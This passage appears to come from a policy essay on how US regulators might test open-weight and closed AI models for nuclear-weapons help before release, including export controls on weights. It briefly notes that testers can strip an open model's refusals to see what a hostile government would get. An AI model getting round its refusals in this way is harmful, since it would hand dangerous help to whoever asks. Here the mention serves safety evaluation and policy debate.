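The order was also useful for only a short time. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out on 9 June. On 4 November Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on his index. On 1 December Amazon, whose chief executive had warned about Fable 5, published the weights of Ergo, which scored about the same as Fable 5. Equal overall scores do not prove equal skill at hacking, and Amazon may have found Ergo safe. Still, the foreigners whom the government barred from Fable 5 in June could download models of similar general ability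 less than six months later.

American developers are the easier part of the problem because the government can act before they publish. It could require the NNSA to test the most capable open-weight models before their release, which the White House's voluntary reviews do not do. The Commerce Department could also stop treating every published model as exempt from export controls. It already controls some published encryption software unless the software meets certain conditions, according to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*. A similar rule could cover weights that fail NNSA testing, though a developer might challenge it under the First Amendment.

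The NNSA needed Anthropic's cooperation to test Claude, but it can download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own secure computers. Its testers can first remove the model's refusals to see the answers a hostile government would get. They cannot do this with a closed foreign model, whose developer could read their questions.

Closed American models can also give early warning of what open-weight models will be able to do. If the NNSA finds that a closed model gives serious help with a nuclear weapon, open-weight models may be able to do the same about three to six months later, judging by the general gap in capability between the two. That is enough time to alert allies and watch suppliers of specialised equipment more closely, but hardly enough to negotiate an agreement with China. The warning depends on somebody testing closed models for nuclear help, which no federal statute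 requires.
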